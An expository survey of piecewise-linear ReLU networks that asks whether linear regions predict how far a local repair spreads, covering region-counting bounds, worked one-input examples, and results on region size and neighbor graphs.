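# Do a network's linear regions predict how far a local behavior fix spreads?

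## Piecewise-linear networks, linear regions and local fixes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are learned from examples. It consists of layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A standard activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as relu(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink. A network that uses only weighted sums, biases and ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear, which means its output is a continuous function made of affine pieces. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as 2x − 1.

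Engineers often want to correct a trained network's mistakes on one or a few inputs without retraining it. But the network uses the same parameters for every input, so correcting its behavior on one can change its behavior on others. The pieces of a piecewise-linear network have sharp borders, so these might show how far a correction spreads.

### Linear regions

A unit is active on an input if its output is positive and inactive if its output is zero. An input's activation pattern records which units are active on it. A linear region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern, following the definition in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025). Within a region, each ReLU either always passes its input through or always returns zero, so the network reduces to a chain of weighted sums. This chain is equivalent to one affine function Tx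 + t, where T and t depend only on the parameters and on which units are active.

A network with one input and three hidden units shows all of this:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(x − 1) − 2 relu(x − 2)

The units have kinks at 0, 1 and 2. Below 0, no unit is active and f(x) = 0. From 0 to 1, only the first is active and f(x) = x. From 1 to 2, the second is also active and f(x) = 2x − 1. Above 2, all three are active and f(x) = 3. The slopes on the four regions are 0, 1, 2 and 0. Three units allow eight on-off combinations, but only four occur, because any input that activates one unit also activates those with lower kinks.

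Every region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. A region contains the inputs that produce one activation pattern, and each unit's state in that pattern puts one linear inequality on the input. A first-layer unit computes an affine function of the input, so one linear inequality holds where the unit is active and the reverse holds where it is inactive. In the example, the pattern "active, active, inactive" requires x > 0, x − 1 > 0 and x − 2 ≤ 0, which leaves the interval from 1 to 2. Deeper units receive inputs that have already passed through ReLUs, but the pattern fixes which of those ReLUs are active, so each deeper unit's weighted sum is also affine in the original input and adds one inequality. Each inequality keeps a half-space, the part of the input space on one side of a flat surface. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, so the straight line between two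 inputs in a region stays inside it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, prove the general statement the same way for any piecewise-linear activation function.

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, work through an example with two layers. The inputs are x and y, and the three first-layer units compute x, y and −y before their ReLUs. If the first two units are active and the third is inactive, x and y are both positive, and the second layer's weighted sums reduce to y − x, y and 0. Requiring the same activation pattern in the second layer adds the condition y > x. Of the six inequalities, one per unit, only x > 0 and y > x are needed to define the region, a wedge on which the whole network computes −x.

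Strictly, a polytope is bounded, so that wedge and everything above 2 in the one-input example are polyhedra, though much of the literature calls them polytopes. The term "linear region" is used even more loosely. Stargalla and colleagues count six conflicting definitions in use, and their two-layer network has seven regions when counted by activation patterns but as few as three when counted by the function alone. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call a set with a single pattern an activation region and keep "linear region" for a stretch on which the output has no kink. The two mostly coincide, but they can differ after an edit. Repair methods generally work with patterns.

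### Local fixes and their spread

A local fix is a change to a trained network meant to correct its output on one input or a small set of inputs. Its spread is the change in output it causes, wanted or not, on inputs that weren't used to compute the fix. Generalization measures the wanted spread as accuracy gained on unseen inputs similar to the repaired ones, and drawdown measures the unwanted spread as accuracy lost on dissimilar inputs.

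Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, measured both generalization and drawdown on a classifier of handwritten digits that scored 96.5% on clean images and 19.5% on images with artificial fog. They computed a repair from 100 digits, using every degree of fog between the clean and foggy versions of each. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on 10,000 foggy test images by 46 points, to 65.5% (generalization), and lowered accuracy on clean images by 5.9 points (drawdown).

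The same authors also repaired an image classifier on 752 photographs that such networks commonly get wrong. Fine-tuning, which runs ordinary gradient descent on the inputs to be repaired, caused 13.4 or 15.4 points of drawdown, depending on its settings. Their own method, which looks for the smallest sufficient change to one layer, caused 5.3 points at the best layer. They reported no generalization for this task because the photographs had no common feature that a repair could use. Generalization is only defined once someone decides which inputs count as similar. Linear regions are appealing partly because they provide a ready-made definition, in which inputs are similar if they lie in the same region.

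Two fixes can also spread by very different amounts and leave a network equally accurate, because an output can change considerably without changing the predicted class. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, repaired ten misread digits in two ways and measured the average change in the network's outputs over the training and test images. Adding a patch changed the outputs by 0.0001, and retraining changed them by 0.0113, about a hundred times as much. Both repaired networks had 98.1% accuracy on the test images, compared with 98.0% before.

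### Three fixes for one error

Suppose f(1.5) = 2 is wrong and the correct output is 1.5. The input lies in the region from 1 to 2, and there are many ways to correct the output. Three of them give exactly 1.5 at that input but differ almost everywhere else.

A region-confined patch is an added subnetwork that changes the output inside a chosen region and almost nowhere else. The simplest version subtracts 0.5 from the output everywhere from 1 to 2 and fades out just beyond that interval, so f(3) is still 3.

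The other two fixes are weight edits, which change parameters the network already has. One changes the outgoing weight of the second unit, whose kink is at 1, from 1 to 0. This removes the term relu(x − 1), so f(3) falls from 3 to 1, while f(0.5) stays the same. The damage keeps growing as x increases. After this edit, the two meanings of "linear region" also give different counts around x = 1. The second unit still switches on at 1, so the activation pattern changes there, but the output now has slope 1 on both sides. Hanin and Rolnick would count two activation regions and one linear region.

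The remaining fix lowers the second unit's bias from −1 to −1.5, which moves its kink from 1 to 1.5. The output drops by x − 1 between 1 and 1.5, and by 0.5 everywhere above that, so f(3) becomes 2.5. The fix also moves a region border, so the repaired input now sits exactly on the border, and 1.2 and 1.9 no longer share a region. Sotoudeh and Thakur use the term "coupling" when one parameter affects both the function's values and its region borders. In their one-input example, raising a weight from 1 to 2 changes the slope of one piece and moves its left border from 1 to 0.5.

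| Input | Original output | Patch on 1 to 2 | Outgoing weight set to 0 | Kink moved to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | −6 | 2.5 |

The inputs 0.5 and 3 are each one border away from the repaired region, but both weight edits change the network's output at 3 and leave it unchanged at 0.5. The number of borders can't explain this difference because it is the same for both inputs. The state of the second unit explains it, since the unit is inactive at 0.5 and active at 3.

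### The argument from regions

There is a tempting argument that regions should govern spread anyway:

1. An engineer computes a fix from an input inside one linear region.
2. The network is affine on that region.
3. So the fix holds across the whole region.
4. So the fix stops at the region's border.

The two premises are safe to assume for a ReLU network and a single input, excluding inputs exactly on a border between regions, but the two inferences need testing.

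Fu and Li say that their patches extend a repair to undetected errors in the same linear region and leave outputs away from that region unchanged. However, they designed the patches to do this. Changing even one weight, by contrast, can affect the output globally, they say. Their result therefore shows that a fix can be designed to follow a linear region, but it doesn't show that fixes generally do so.

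The inference that the fix holds across the region could mean that the correction is one affine function there. This is true of the patch and the zeroed weight but not of the moved kink, whose correction bends at 1.5. The inference could also mean that the corrected outputs are right throughout the region. An affine correction doesn't guarantee this, because infinitely many straight lines pass through the one known answer. If the right output between 1 and 2 is x, zeroing the weight repairs the whole region, but the patch gives 0.9 instead of 1.2 at x = 1.2. If the right output is instead the old one minus 0.5, the patch is the fix that succeeds.

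Fu and Li give a reason to expect errors to cover more than a single point. If a specification requires outputs to stay within some range and one input violates it, then almost certainly infinitely many others in the same linear region do too. This is correct, but mostly because the network is continuous. A smooth network with no linear regions would also have a small ball of bad inputs around each violation.

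Even for the patch, the inference about the border is not strictly correct. Because the network's output is continuous, a correction that stopped exactly at the borders would have to equal zero at both 1 and 2, and an affine function that is zero at both ends of an interval is zero in between. A patch that keeps the network continuous must therefore extend a little beyond the region. For weight edits, the inference has a more basic problem, because the network being affine in one region implies nothing about how the edited parameter affects the output elsewhere.

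It is also unclear how much the map changes at a border in a large network. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed polytopes as basic units for describing what a network has learned, because the network applies a single map within each one. But they expected nearby polytopes to apply similar maps. Two neighbors differ in the state of only one unit, which matters little unless that unit's weights are unusually large. They acknowledged that polytopes are much harder to reason about than directions in activation space, and would need to give greater predictive power to justify the difficulty. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) makes a related point about linearization, which replaces a network with its tangent at one input. Linearization is exact within a region, but it can stay nearly right across many regions because the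 gradient changes little from one to the next. In the three-unit example, crossing a border changes the map a lot because each unit contributes so much of the output.

### Three senses of "predict"

Whether linear regions predict how far a fix spreads depends on how strict the prediction must be. The strictest kind is an exact bound, which holds for every input in some set. Fu and Li prove such a bound for their patches. If a patch fades out steeply enough, outputs stay the same in every region that does not touch the repaired one, and any touching region that met the specification still meets it.

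Bounds are also possible for weight edits, at least in small networks. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, treat several kinds of edit, including the two in the running example, zeroing an outgoing weight and shifting a hidden unit's bias. A solver searches a box of inputs for one that violates a claim about the edited network, and if it proves that none exists, the claim holds throughout the box. Testing a finite list of inputs can't replace this proof, because three ReLUs can form a narrow tent-shaped function that is zero at every tested input and positive somewhere in between. One edited network passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, although the behavior that the edit should have removed remained in a band 0.0006 wide.

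A weaker test is to make many fixes, measure how far each one spreads, and check whether the spread correlates with some quantity known in advance. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a regularity of this type. Oskin trained a language model whose units tend to fire fully or not at all, and found that edits to its deep layers were 50 to 184 times more local than edits to conventional neurons. Such a figure helps in choosing where to edit, but it doesn't guarantee how far the next edit will spread.

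To explain a fix's spread is to show why it reaches one input and misses another. We can do this completely for the zeroed weight. Zeroing it removes the term relu(x − 1), so the output falls by exactly that amount wherever the second unit is active. In a network with millions of units, the same kind of explanation may be correct but too unwieldy to use for calculating how far a fix spreads.

These senses are easy to confuse, and correlation is the most likely to mislead. Inputs that share a region also tend to be close to each other, and a continuous network gives similar outputs for close inputs whatever its regions look like. If a fix spreads more inside the repaired region than outside it, distance alone could explain the difference. A fair test must compare inputs equally far from the repaired one, some inside its region and some outside it.

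## Counting linear regions

Researchers have studied the number of linear regions more than any of their other properties, mostly as a measure of how complicated a function a network can compute. The number also seems relevant to fixes, because if a fix tended to stay inside its region, a network that divided the same inputs into more regions would confine each fix to a smaller share of those inputs. To judge this, we need to know how many regions networks have, which is usually far fewer than they could have.

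### One layer

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches between active and inactive along one flat surface, called a hyperplane. With two inputs this is a straight line, and with one input it is a point. The regions are the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a space of d dimensions, where n is the number of units and d is the number of inputs. Thomas Zaslavsky proved in 1975 that there are at most

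C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

of these pieces, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n.

Ten units on two inputs can therefore make up to 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 regions, so at least 968 of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible on-off activation patterns never occur. We can derive this limit by adding the ten lines one at a time. The fifth line, for example, crosses each of the four earlier lines at most once. Those crossings divide it into at most five stretches, and each stretch cuts one existing region in two. So the fifth line adds at most five regions, the sixth adds at most six, and the total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56.

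A single layer normally reaches the maximum, because randomly placed lines are almost never parallel and three of them almost never meet at a point. With one input, the formula gives n + 1, which is why the three-unit network f had four regions. With at least as many inputs as units, it gives 2^n, so ten units applied to a 784-pixel image can produce all 1,024 patterns.

### How depth multiplies regions

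A deeper network can make far more regions from the same number of units, by folding its input. Suppose that a layer of two units computes

t(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 0.5)

Between 0 and 1, this rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0. The inputs x and 1 − x give the same value, as if the layer had folded the interval in half. If the next layer computes t again from that value, its kink at 0.5 appears at both x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, since t equals 0.5 at both. The result has four pieces between 0 and 1. A third layer makes eight, and ten layers make 1,024 with 20 units in total, whereas a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21.

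Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, turned folding into a general lower bound on the maximum. They assign an equal share of each layer's units to each input. In a layer of n units, each input gets ⌊n/d⌋ of them, where the brackets mean rounding down, and these units fold that input's axis into ⌊n/d⌋ segments. All the units together divide the space into a grid of ⌊n/d⌋^d cells and map every cell onto the same cube, which the next layer folds again. The last layer does not fold the cube but cuts it into as many regions as one layer can. A network with d inputs and L hidden layers, of n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, can therefore have at least

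⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_(L−1)/d⌋^d × (C(n_L,0) + … + C(n_L,d))

regions, provided that every layer has at least d units. For two layers of ten units on two inputs, this is 5² × 56 = 1,400. An earlier bound, from *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), lacked the exponent d and gave only 5 × 56 = 280. One layer of 20 units makes at most 211.

### Upper bounds

The simplest upper bound on the number of linear regions in a network with N units is 2^N, because each region has its own activation pattern. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) derives a much lower bound by accounting for the information lost when units are inactive.

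In a network with two inputs and two layers of two units, the first layer's two lines make four regions. In one region both units are active, so the layer's output varies in two dimensions and the second layer can cut the region into four. In two regions only one unit is active, so the output varies along a line and the second layer can cut each region into three. In the last region neither unit is active, so the output is constant and the second layer can't divide the region. The total is at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11, whereas the simplest bound gives 2⁴ = 16.

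The general bound applies the same reasoning to every layer. It is the sum of the products

C(n₁,j₁) × C(n₂,j₂) × … × C(n_L,j_L)

over all allowed choices of j₁, …, j_L. Here j₁ stands for the number of inactive units in the first layer, and so on. Each j runs from 0 up to a limit: it cannot exceed the number of inputs, the number of units in its own layer, or the number of units still active in any earlier layer. For two layers of ten units on two inputs, the bound is 56 × 56 = 3,136. Serra and colleagues also improved the folding construction to get one more segment from each group of units, which raises the lower bound from 1,400 to 6² × 56 = 2,016. The true maximum for this network is therefore between 2,016 and 3,136. With a single input and at least three units per layer, they found the maximum exactly: multiply together the number of units plus one for every layer.

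The bound still allows too many active units. On a line cut by four units, it allows one region with all four active and four regions with three active. Only one unit switches at each border, so only the regions next to the fully active one can have three active, and there are at most two of these. *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks* (Xie, Chen and Li, 2020) uses this limit to tighten the bound, and extends it to networks with pooling and with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) covers convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image.

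Dividing the same units among more layers can lower the maximum number of linear regions. When there are at least as many inputs as units, one layer can produce every activation pattern, and Serra and colleagues proved that dividing those units equally among several layers must produce fewer. On a 784-pixel image, 22 units in one layer can make 4,194,304 regions, but their bound limits two layers of 11 to 2,449,868. The usual claim that deep networks have exponentially more regions applies to networks with few inputs compared with their number of units.

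### How many regions networks usually have

All of these bounds concern the most regions a network can have under any choice of weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, studied the average number of regions when the weights and biases are random, as they are before training. They proved that the expected number of regions along a line segment grows in proportion to the number of units, regardless of how many layers the units form.

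Their reasoning counts the borders that each unit adds. As an input moves along the segment, the unit's weighted sum goes up and down, and the unit switches whenever the sum crosses a threshold set by its bias. In a deep network the sum can zigzag, so it could cross the threshold many times. But the threshold is random, and small zigzags will usually miss it. The expected number of crossings is therefore limited by the total vertical distance that the sum travels. If the probability density of the bias never exceeds C_bias, the expected number is at most C_bias times that distance. If the steepness of the sum averages at most C_grad, the distance averages at most C_grad times the length of the segment. A network with N units then has, on average, at most

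1 + N × C_bias × C_grad × length

regions on the segment. Depth can only matter through the steepness.

This assumes that the weights have a joint probability density, and that the biases do too once the weights are known, which rules out exact coincidences such as every bias being zero. Both constants must also be finite and should not grow with depth. For ReLU networks with standard random weights, Hanin and Rolnick showed that C_grad depends on the sum of 1/width over the layers, so it stays moderate unless the network is very deep and narrow.

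The folding network violates the assumption about steepness. Each layer doubles the slope, so after ten layers the slope is 1,024, the same as the number of pieces. Such networks are also fragile. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar zigzag network, devised by Matus Telgarsky, and most of its pieces disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that high counts aren't confined to isolated choices of weights, because a small enough change to the weights preserves every region. Both can be true, because how small the change must be depends on the size of the regions, and each of the folding network's 1,024 pieces is less than a thousandth of a unit wide.

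In their paper on activation patterns, Hanin and Rolnick extended the result from lines to the whole input space. They assumed that the network has one output and that no two connections share a weight. The second condition excludes convolutional networks, though they expected a similar result for these. If a network has N units and d inputs, with N at least as large as d, the expected number of regions per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most (TN)^d / d!, where T depends on C_bias and C_grad. A rougher argument suggests that the total number of regions over all inputs is about N^d / d!, close to the count for a single layer.

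Their experiments are consistent with this. Networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units had about 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions at the start of training. One layer of 96 units would make 4,657. The folding construction shows that a three-layer network of this size could have more than 34 million.

The theory allows C_grad and C_bias to grow during training, so only experiments can show whether the count stays low. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until they classified 95–98% of test images correctly. The number of regions along lines through the input space began close to the number of units, fell slightly, and then recovered. They also tried to raise the count by making networks memorize random labels, which should favor functions with many pieces. The count rose slightly with the amount to memorize, but never by more than a small factor.

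"Few" regions here means few on a line or a plane. When a network has N hidden units and more than N inputs, the bound for the whole input space is 2^N regions per unit of volume, which is no better than counting every possible activation pattern. For a digit classifier with 96 hidden units and 784 inputs, the theorem permits up to 2^96 regions per unit of volume.

### Other piecewise-linear activations

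*On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Goujon, Etemadi and Unser, 2023) extends these results from ReLU to any continuous piecewise-linear activation, including maxout units, which output the largest of several affine functions. Transformers with smooth activations need a different approach. If each unit has κ linear pieces and each of the L layers has W units, where W is at least the number of inputs d, the maximum number of regions is at most (κW)^(Ld). Depth is in the exponent of this bound, while width and κ are only in the base. The bound on the expected number of borders along a path is proportional to the product of depth, width and κ.

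The proof depends on how the path's length changes from layer to layer. Each layer maps the path to a new one, and the next layer adds borders in proportion to the new path's length. Each layer therefore adds about the same number of borders if layers preserve length on average, and twice as many as the layer before if each layer doubles the length. The folding network doubles the length at each layer because t maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto a path that goes from 0 up to 1 and back. Its ten layers add 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 borders, which gives 1,024 pieces.

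Goujon and colleagues give an intuitive reason why ordinary networks don't do this. Early layers cut the input space into small regions. A layer with moderate slopes maps a small region to a small set of values, so few later units switch inside it. Their proof assumes that the layers' parameters are random and independent of each other. They acknowledge that this usually holds at the start of training but not afterwards.

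### Counting the regions of a particular network

Bounds and averages describe a type of network, but an engineer repairing a network has one particular set of weights. Serra and colleagues developed a way to count its regions exactly with mixed-integer programming, a method for solving systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each unit, let a be its weighted sum plus its bias. The program has a variable z that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't, and two variables p and q that cannot be negative. The constraints are

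a = p − q, p ≤ Mz, q ≤ M(1 − z)

where M is a number larger than a can ever be in size. If z = 1, then q must be 0 and the unit outputs p = a. If z = 0, then p must be 0, the unit outputs nothing, and a cannot be positive. A solver searches a box of inputs for every combination of z values that satisfies all the constraints, and each combination is one activation pattern. Patterns that occur only on a border could inflate the count. To exclude them, the solver maximizes the smallest output among the active units, and a pattern counts only if this is above zero.

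Serra and colleagues used this to count all the regions of MNIST networks with 22 hidden units in two layers, for pixel values between 0 and 1. Even at this size, the median running time was about 450,000 times as long with 19 units in the first layer and 3 in the second as with 1 in the first and 21 in the second. The solver has to find every region, and one more unit can double their number. Xie and colleagues call direct counting "difficult, if not impossible" and use upper bounds instead.

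The same constraints are useful even without a full count. Huchette and colleagues recommend them for questions about a trained network because inspecting every piece is impractical. To produce a certificate like those of Uddin and colleagues, a solver can rule out large groups of patterns without listing them.

Another option is to count only the regions that meet a line or a plane. Hanin and Rolnick do this by adding one unit at a time, starting with the first layer. They keep a list of the current regions and the affine functions on them. For each new unit, they compute its weighted sum plus bias at the corners of every region. If the sign differs between corners of a region, the unit's border passes through that region, and they split it in two. This finds every region on the line or plane, however small.

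Counting regions along a line takes little computation even for large networks, since the number of regions is usually close to the number of units. A repair that must hold along a whole segment, such as Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair for every degree of fog, therefore has a manageable number of pieces. But each extra dimension makes the count much larger. For a network of 192 units, the estimate N^k / k! gives about 18,000 regions on a plane, 1.2 million in three dimensions, 2.2 billion in five and 2 × 10^16 in ten. An MNIST image has 784 dimensions. The number of corners also becomes a problem, because a simple box in 784 dimensions has 2^784 corners.

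### Why a count does not determine spread

The papers that developed these counts include no network repairs, so they don't directly test whether fixes are more local in networks with more regions. Serra and colleagues did compare region counts with accuracy. The two were related among networks without a very narrow layer, but networks with a narrow layer could have many regions and still classify poorly.

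For spread, a small example shows that the count is not enough. Take the network f from before, and reverse each unit so that it is active to the left of its kink instead of the right:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(x − 1) − 2 relu(x − 2)

g(x) = 3 + relu(−x) + relu(1 − x) − 2 relu(2 − x)

f and g are the same function. Below 0, all three of g's units are active, and the sum is 3 − x + 1 − x − 4 + 2x = 0. From 0 to 1 it is 3 + 1 − x − 4 + 2x = x. From 1 to 2 it is 3 − 4 + 2x = 2x − 1, and above 2 it is 3. So f and g have the same number of regions, the same borders, and the same affine function on every region. Now we make the same edit to both by setting the outgoing weight of the unit with its kink at 1 to zero.

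| Input | Output before, f and g | f after the edit | g after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The edit changes f only above 1 and g only below 1. It corrects the error at 1.5 in f but has no effect there in g, because the edited unit of g is inactive at that point. The only unit of g active at 1.5 is the one with its kink at 2. Changing its outgoing weight from −2 to −3 gives g(1.5) = 1.5, but it also lowers g(0.5) from 0.5 to −1 and leaves g(3) unchanged. An engineer who knew the function exactly, but not which units computed it, could not predict which way a fix would spread.

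The count also does not measure how much the affine function changes from one region to the next. Let h(x) = relu(x) + 0.1 relu(x − 1) − 1.1 relu(x − 2). This network has the same borders and activation patterns as f, but its slope changes by only 0.1 at x = 1, where the slope of f changes by 1. Setting the second unit's outgoing weight to zero lowers h(3) from 2.1 to 1.9, and the same edit lowers f(3) from 3 to 1.

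The count can also change while the spread stays the same. Adding 1,000 units to f, all with different kinks between 5 and 6, increases the number of regions from four to 1,004. Setting the second unit's outgoing weight to zero still subtracts relu(x − 1) from the output at every input.

Fixes might still tend to be more local in networks with more regions, for example because those networks have more units and each unit contributes less to the output. In that case, the number of units would explain the locality, rather than the number of regions. The number of regions also barely changes while a network goes from random guessing to 95% accuracy or better, so we can learn little from it about anything that depends on what the network has learned.

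Folding even gives a reason to expect the opposite relationship. As Montúfar and colleagues emphasize, a folding network has so many regions because it reuses the same later computation in many parts of the input space. Editing that computation changes all of those parts together. In the ten-layer folding network, the last layer's second unit is active on 256 separate intervals between 0 and 1. Changing its outgoing weight alters the output on all of these intervals, which together contain 512 of the 1,024 regions.

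## The size, shape and neighbors of linear regions

An engineer computes a fix at a particular input, so the regions around real data matter most. If those regions are tiny, a fix that stayed inside one would correct almost no other inputs. We also have little reason to expect a fix to stop at the border between two neighboring regions if the network applies nearly the same affine function in both.

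### The distance to the nearest border

For each unit, let a(x) be its weighted sum plus bias at the input x. Within one region a is affine, so the distance to the surface where the unit switches is |a(x)| divided by the length of a's gradient. The nearest border belongs to the unit with the smallest distance, which gives the exact formula that Hanin and Rolnick use:

distance = the minimum over all units of |a(x)| / ‖∇a(x)‖

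In the three-unit network f, every gradient has length 1, so the distance to each unit's border is |a|. At x = 1.5, the values of a are 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the nearest border is 0.5 away. In a deep network, a later unit's surface may bend outside the current region, but an input must cross a nearer border to reach the bend, so the smallest calculated distance is still the distance to the nearest border.

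Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights and a random input from a bounded set, the average distance from the input to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of units. They first bound the total area of the borders, which is on average at most A × N per unit of volume, where N is the number of units and A depends on how steep the weighted sums are and how concentrated the biases are. The points within a distance ε of a border form a layer of thickness 2ε, so they fill at most about 2ε × A × N of each unit of volume. If ε = 1/(4AN), this bound is half, so at least half of all inputs are farther than ε from any border and the average distance is at least ε/2.

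The theorem gives no upper limit, but the distances measured on MNIST networks were small. At 10,000 random points with the same average pixel statistics as the digits, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, which is between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network of 192 units. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing a single pixel by 1% of its range moves an image by 0.01, which is farther than that. Training and test images gave similar results. Distances for individual inputs varied widely around the average, and in one small network they covered many orders of magnitude.

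### Counting the regions in a small ball

Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, bound the number of regions in a ball of radius r around an input. They compute, layer by layer, how much each unit's weighted sum could change within this ball. If the largest possible change is smaller than |a(x)|, the unit cannot switch. If C units might switch, the ball meets at most 2^C regions.

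For a first-layer unit, the largest change is r times the length of its weight vector. For a later unit, the algorithm separates the previous layer's units into those that keep the same affine function throughout the ball and those that may not. It combines the first group into one affine function, whose largest change is r times the length of its gradient. For the second group, it multiplies each unit's largest change by the size of the connecting weight and adds the results. This sum ignores any cancellation between units, so the bound can be loose for large balls.

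In f, a ball of radius 0.4 around 1.5 contains no kinks, so C = 0 and the ball lies in one region. With a radius of 0.6, the units with kinks at 1 and 2 might both switch, so the bound is four regions. The ball is then the interval from 0.9 to 2.1, which meets only three.

C = 0 is the most useful case for repair. It proves that every input within distance r is in the same region as the repaired input, so a fix that holds across the region holds for all of those inputs. The check takes little compute because it doesn't list any regions.

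### Narrow regions that reach far

The distance to the nearest border measures a region only in its narrowest direction. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, examined whole regions around test digits, in networks with three layers of 1,024 units. In these networks, 4,640 inequalities define each region, one for each of the 3,072 units and two for each pixel, which keep its value between −1 and 1. For each of 1,000 test digits and each of the ten classes, they searched the digit's region for the image to which the network gives the highest probability of being in that class.

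The farthest of these images was on average 24 or 26 units from the original digit, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The space of allowed images measures 56 units from corner to corner. If Hanin and Rolnick's measurements carried over to a network of this size, the nearest border would be less than 0.001 units away. A region can therefore be extremely thin in one direction and extend across much of the input space in another.

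One region can also contain several classes. With the smaller learning rate, the region around a test digit contained images that the network assigned to 8.8 of the ten classes on average. With the larger one, the average was 1.1, though both networks classified about 98% of test digits correctly. At the smaller learning rate, batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values during training, reduced the average from 8.8 to 2.6. Dropout, which randomly disables units during training, reduced it to 1.0. But in small convolutional networks that classify color photographs, batch normalization raised the average from 7.8 to 10.0.

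Hanin and Rolnick expected that two inputs in the same region would rarely belong to different classes, and Zhang and Wu present their own result as contradicting this. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Hanin and Rolnick were discussing inputs closer together than the typical distance to a border, while Zhang and Wu's images are often tens of units apart and need not look like digits.

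The result is a problem for fixes that treat inputs in the same region as similar. Two almost identical images are in different regions if even one of the 3,072 units differs between them. A single region can also contain images from most of the classes, so a fix that changed every label in the region to "7" would be wrong for many of those images.

### The graph of neighboring regions

In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) represent a network's linear regions as a graph. Each region is a node, and an edge joins two regions that share a face, a flat piece of border with one dimension fewer than the input space. Their theorems hold for every fully connected ReLU network, apart from exceptional choices of weights, such as those that make two borders exactly parallel.

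Their main theorem is that regions have at most 2d neighbors on average, where d is the number of inputs, regardless of the network's width and depth. Each face joins two regions, so the average number of neighbors is twice the number of faces divided by the number of regions. It is therefore enough to show that there are at most d times as many faces as regions.

Gaines and Bi prove this by adding the units' borders one at a time. Suppose a new border has P flat pieces. Each piece cuts one region in two, adding P regions. Each piece is also a new face, and the new border cuts an old face in two at each of their Q crossings, so the number of faces rises by P + Q. The new border is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the old borders divide into P regions with Q faces. By the same theorem in one dimension fewer, Q is at most (d − 1)P. The number of faces therefore rises by at most dP,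 or d per new region.

The four regions of f form a chain with three borders, so they have 1.5 neighbors on average, and the limit is 2. Ten lines in a plane make 56 regions. The other nine lines cut each line into ten pieces, so there are 100 borders and an average of 200/56, or about 3.6 neighbors, and the limit is 4. Gaines and Bi also proved that adding a unit to the last layer, or in a new layer after it, always raises the average, and that the average converges to 2d as a single layer grows. Every region has at least d neighbors, or as many as there are first-layer units if that is fewer.

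For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the limit is an average of 2 × 784 = 1,568 neighbors per region. In Zhang and Wu's network of 3,072 units, at most about half of the units therefore form a face of the average region.

Gaines and Bi also limit the graph's diameter, which is the largest number of borders that the shortest route between two regions has to cross. In a one-layer network, a straight line crosses each unit's border at most once. With two layers, the line passes through at most n₁ + 1 pieces made by the n₁ first-layer units. Each second-layer border is flat inside each piece, so the line crosses it at most once per piece. Continuing in this way gives a limit of

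(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1)

which does not depend on the number of inputs. This is the same product that Serra and colleagues found for the maximum number of regions of a one-input network, because both count the regions that a line can meet. Ordinary networks have far fewer regions on a line, so their diameters should be far smaller too. Gaines and Bi also prove a lower limit, proportional to the logarithm of the number of regions divided by the logarithm of the number of units, but even for millions of regions this guarantees only a few steps.

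They tested the theorems by listing every region of small networks trained to separate three clusters of points. The networks below have four layers of 16 units, and each row is an average over several networks.

| Inputs | Regions | Average neighbors | Limit on average neighbors | Estimated diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,128 | 3.94 | 4 | 81 |
| 3 | 54,900 | 5.91 | 6 | 82 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 7.85 | 8 | 76 |
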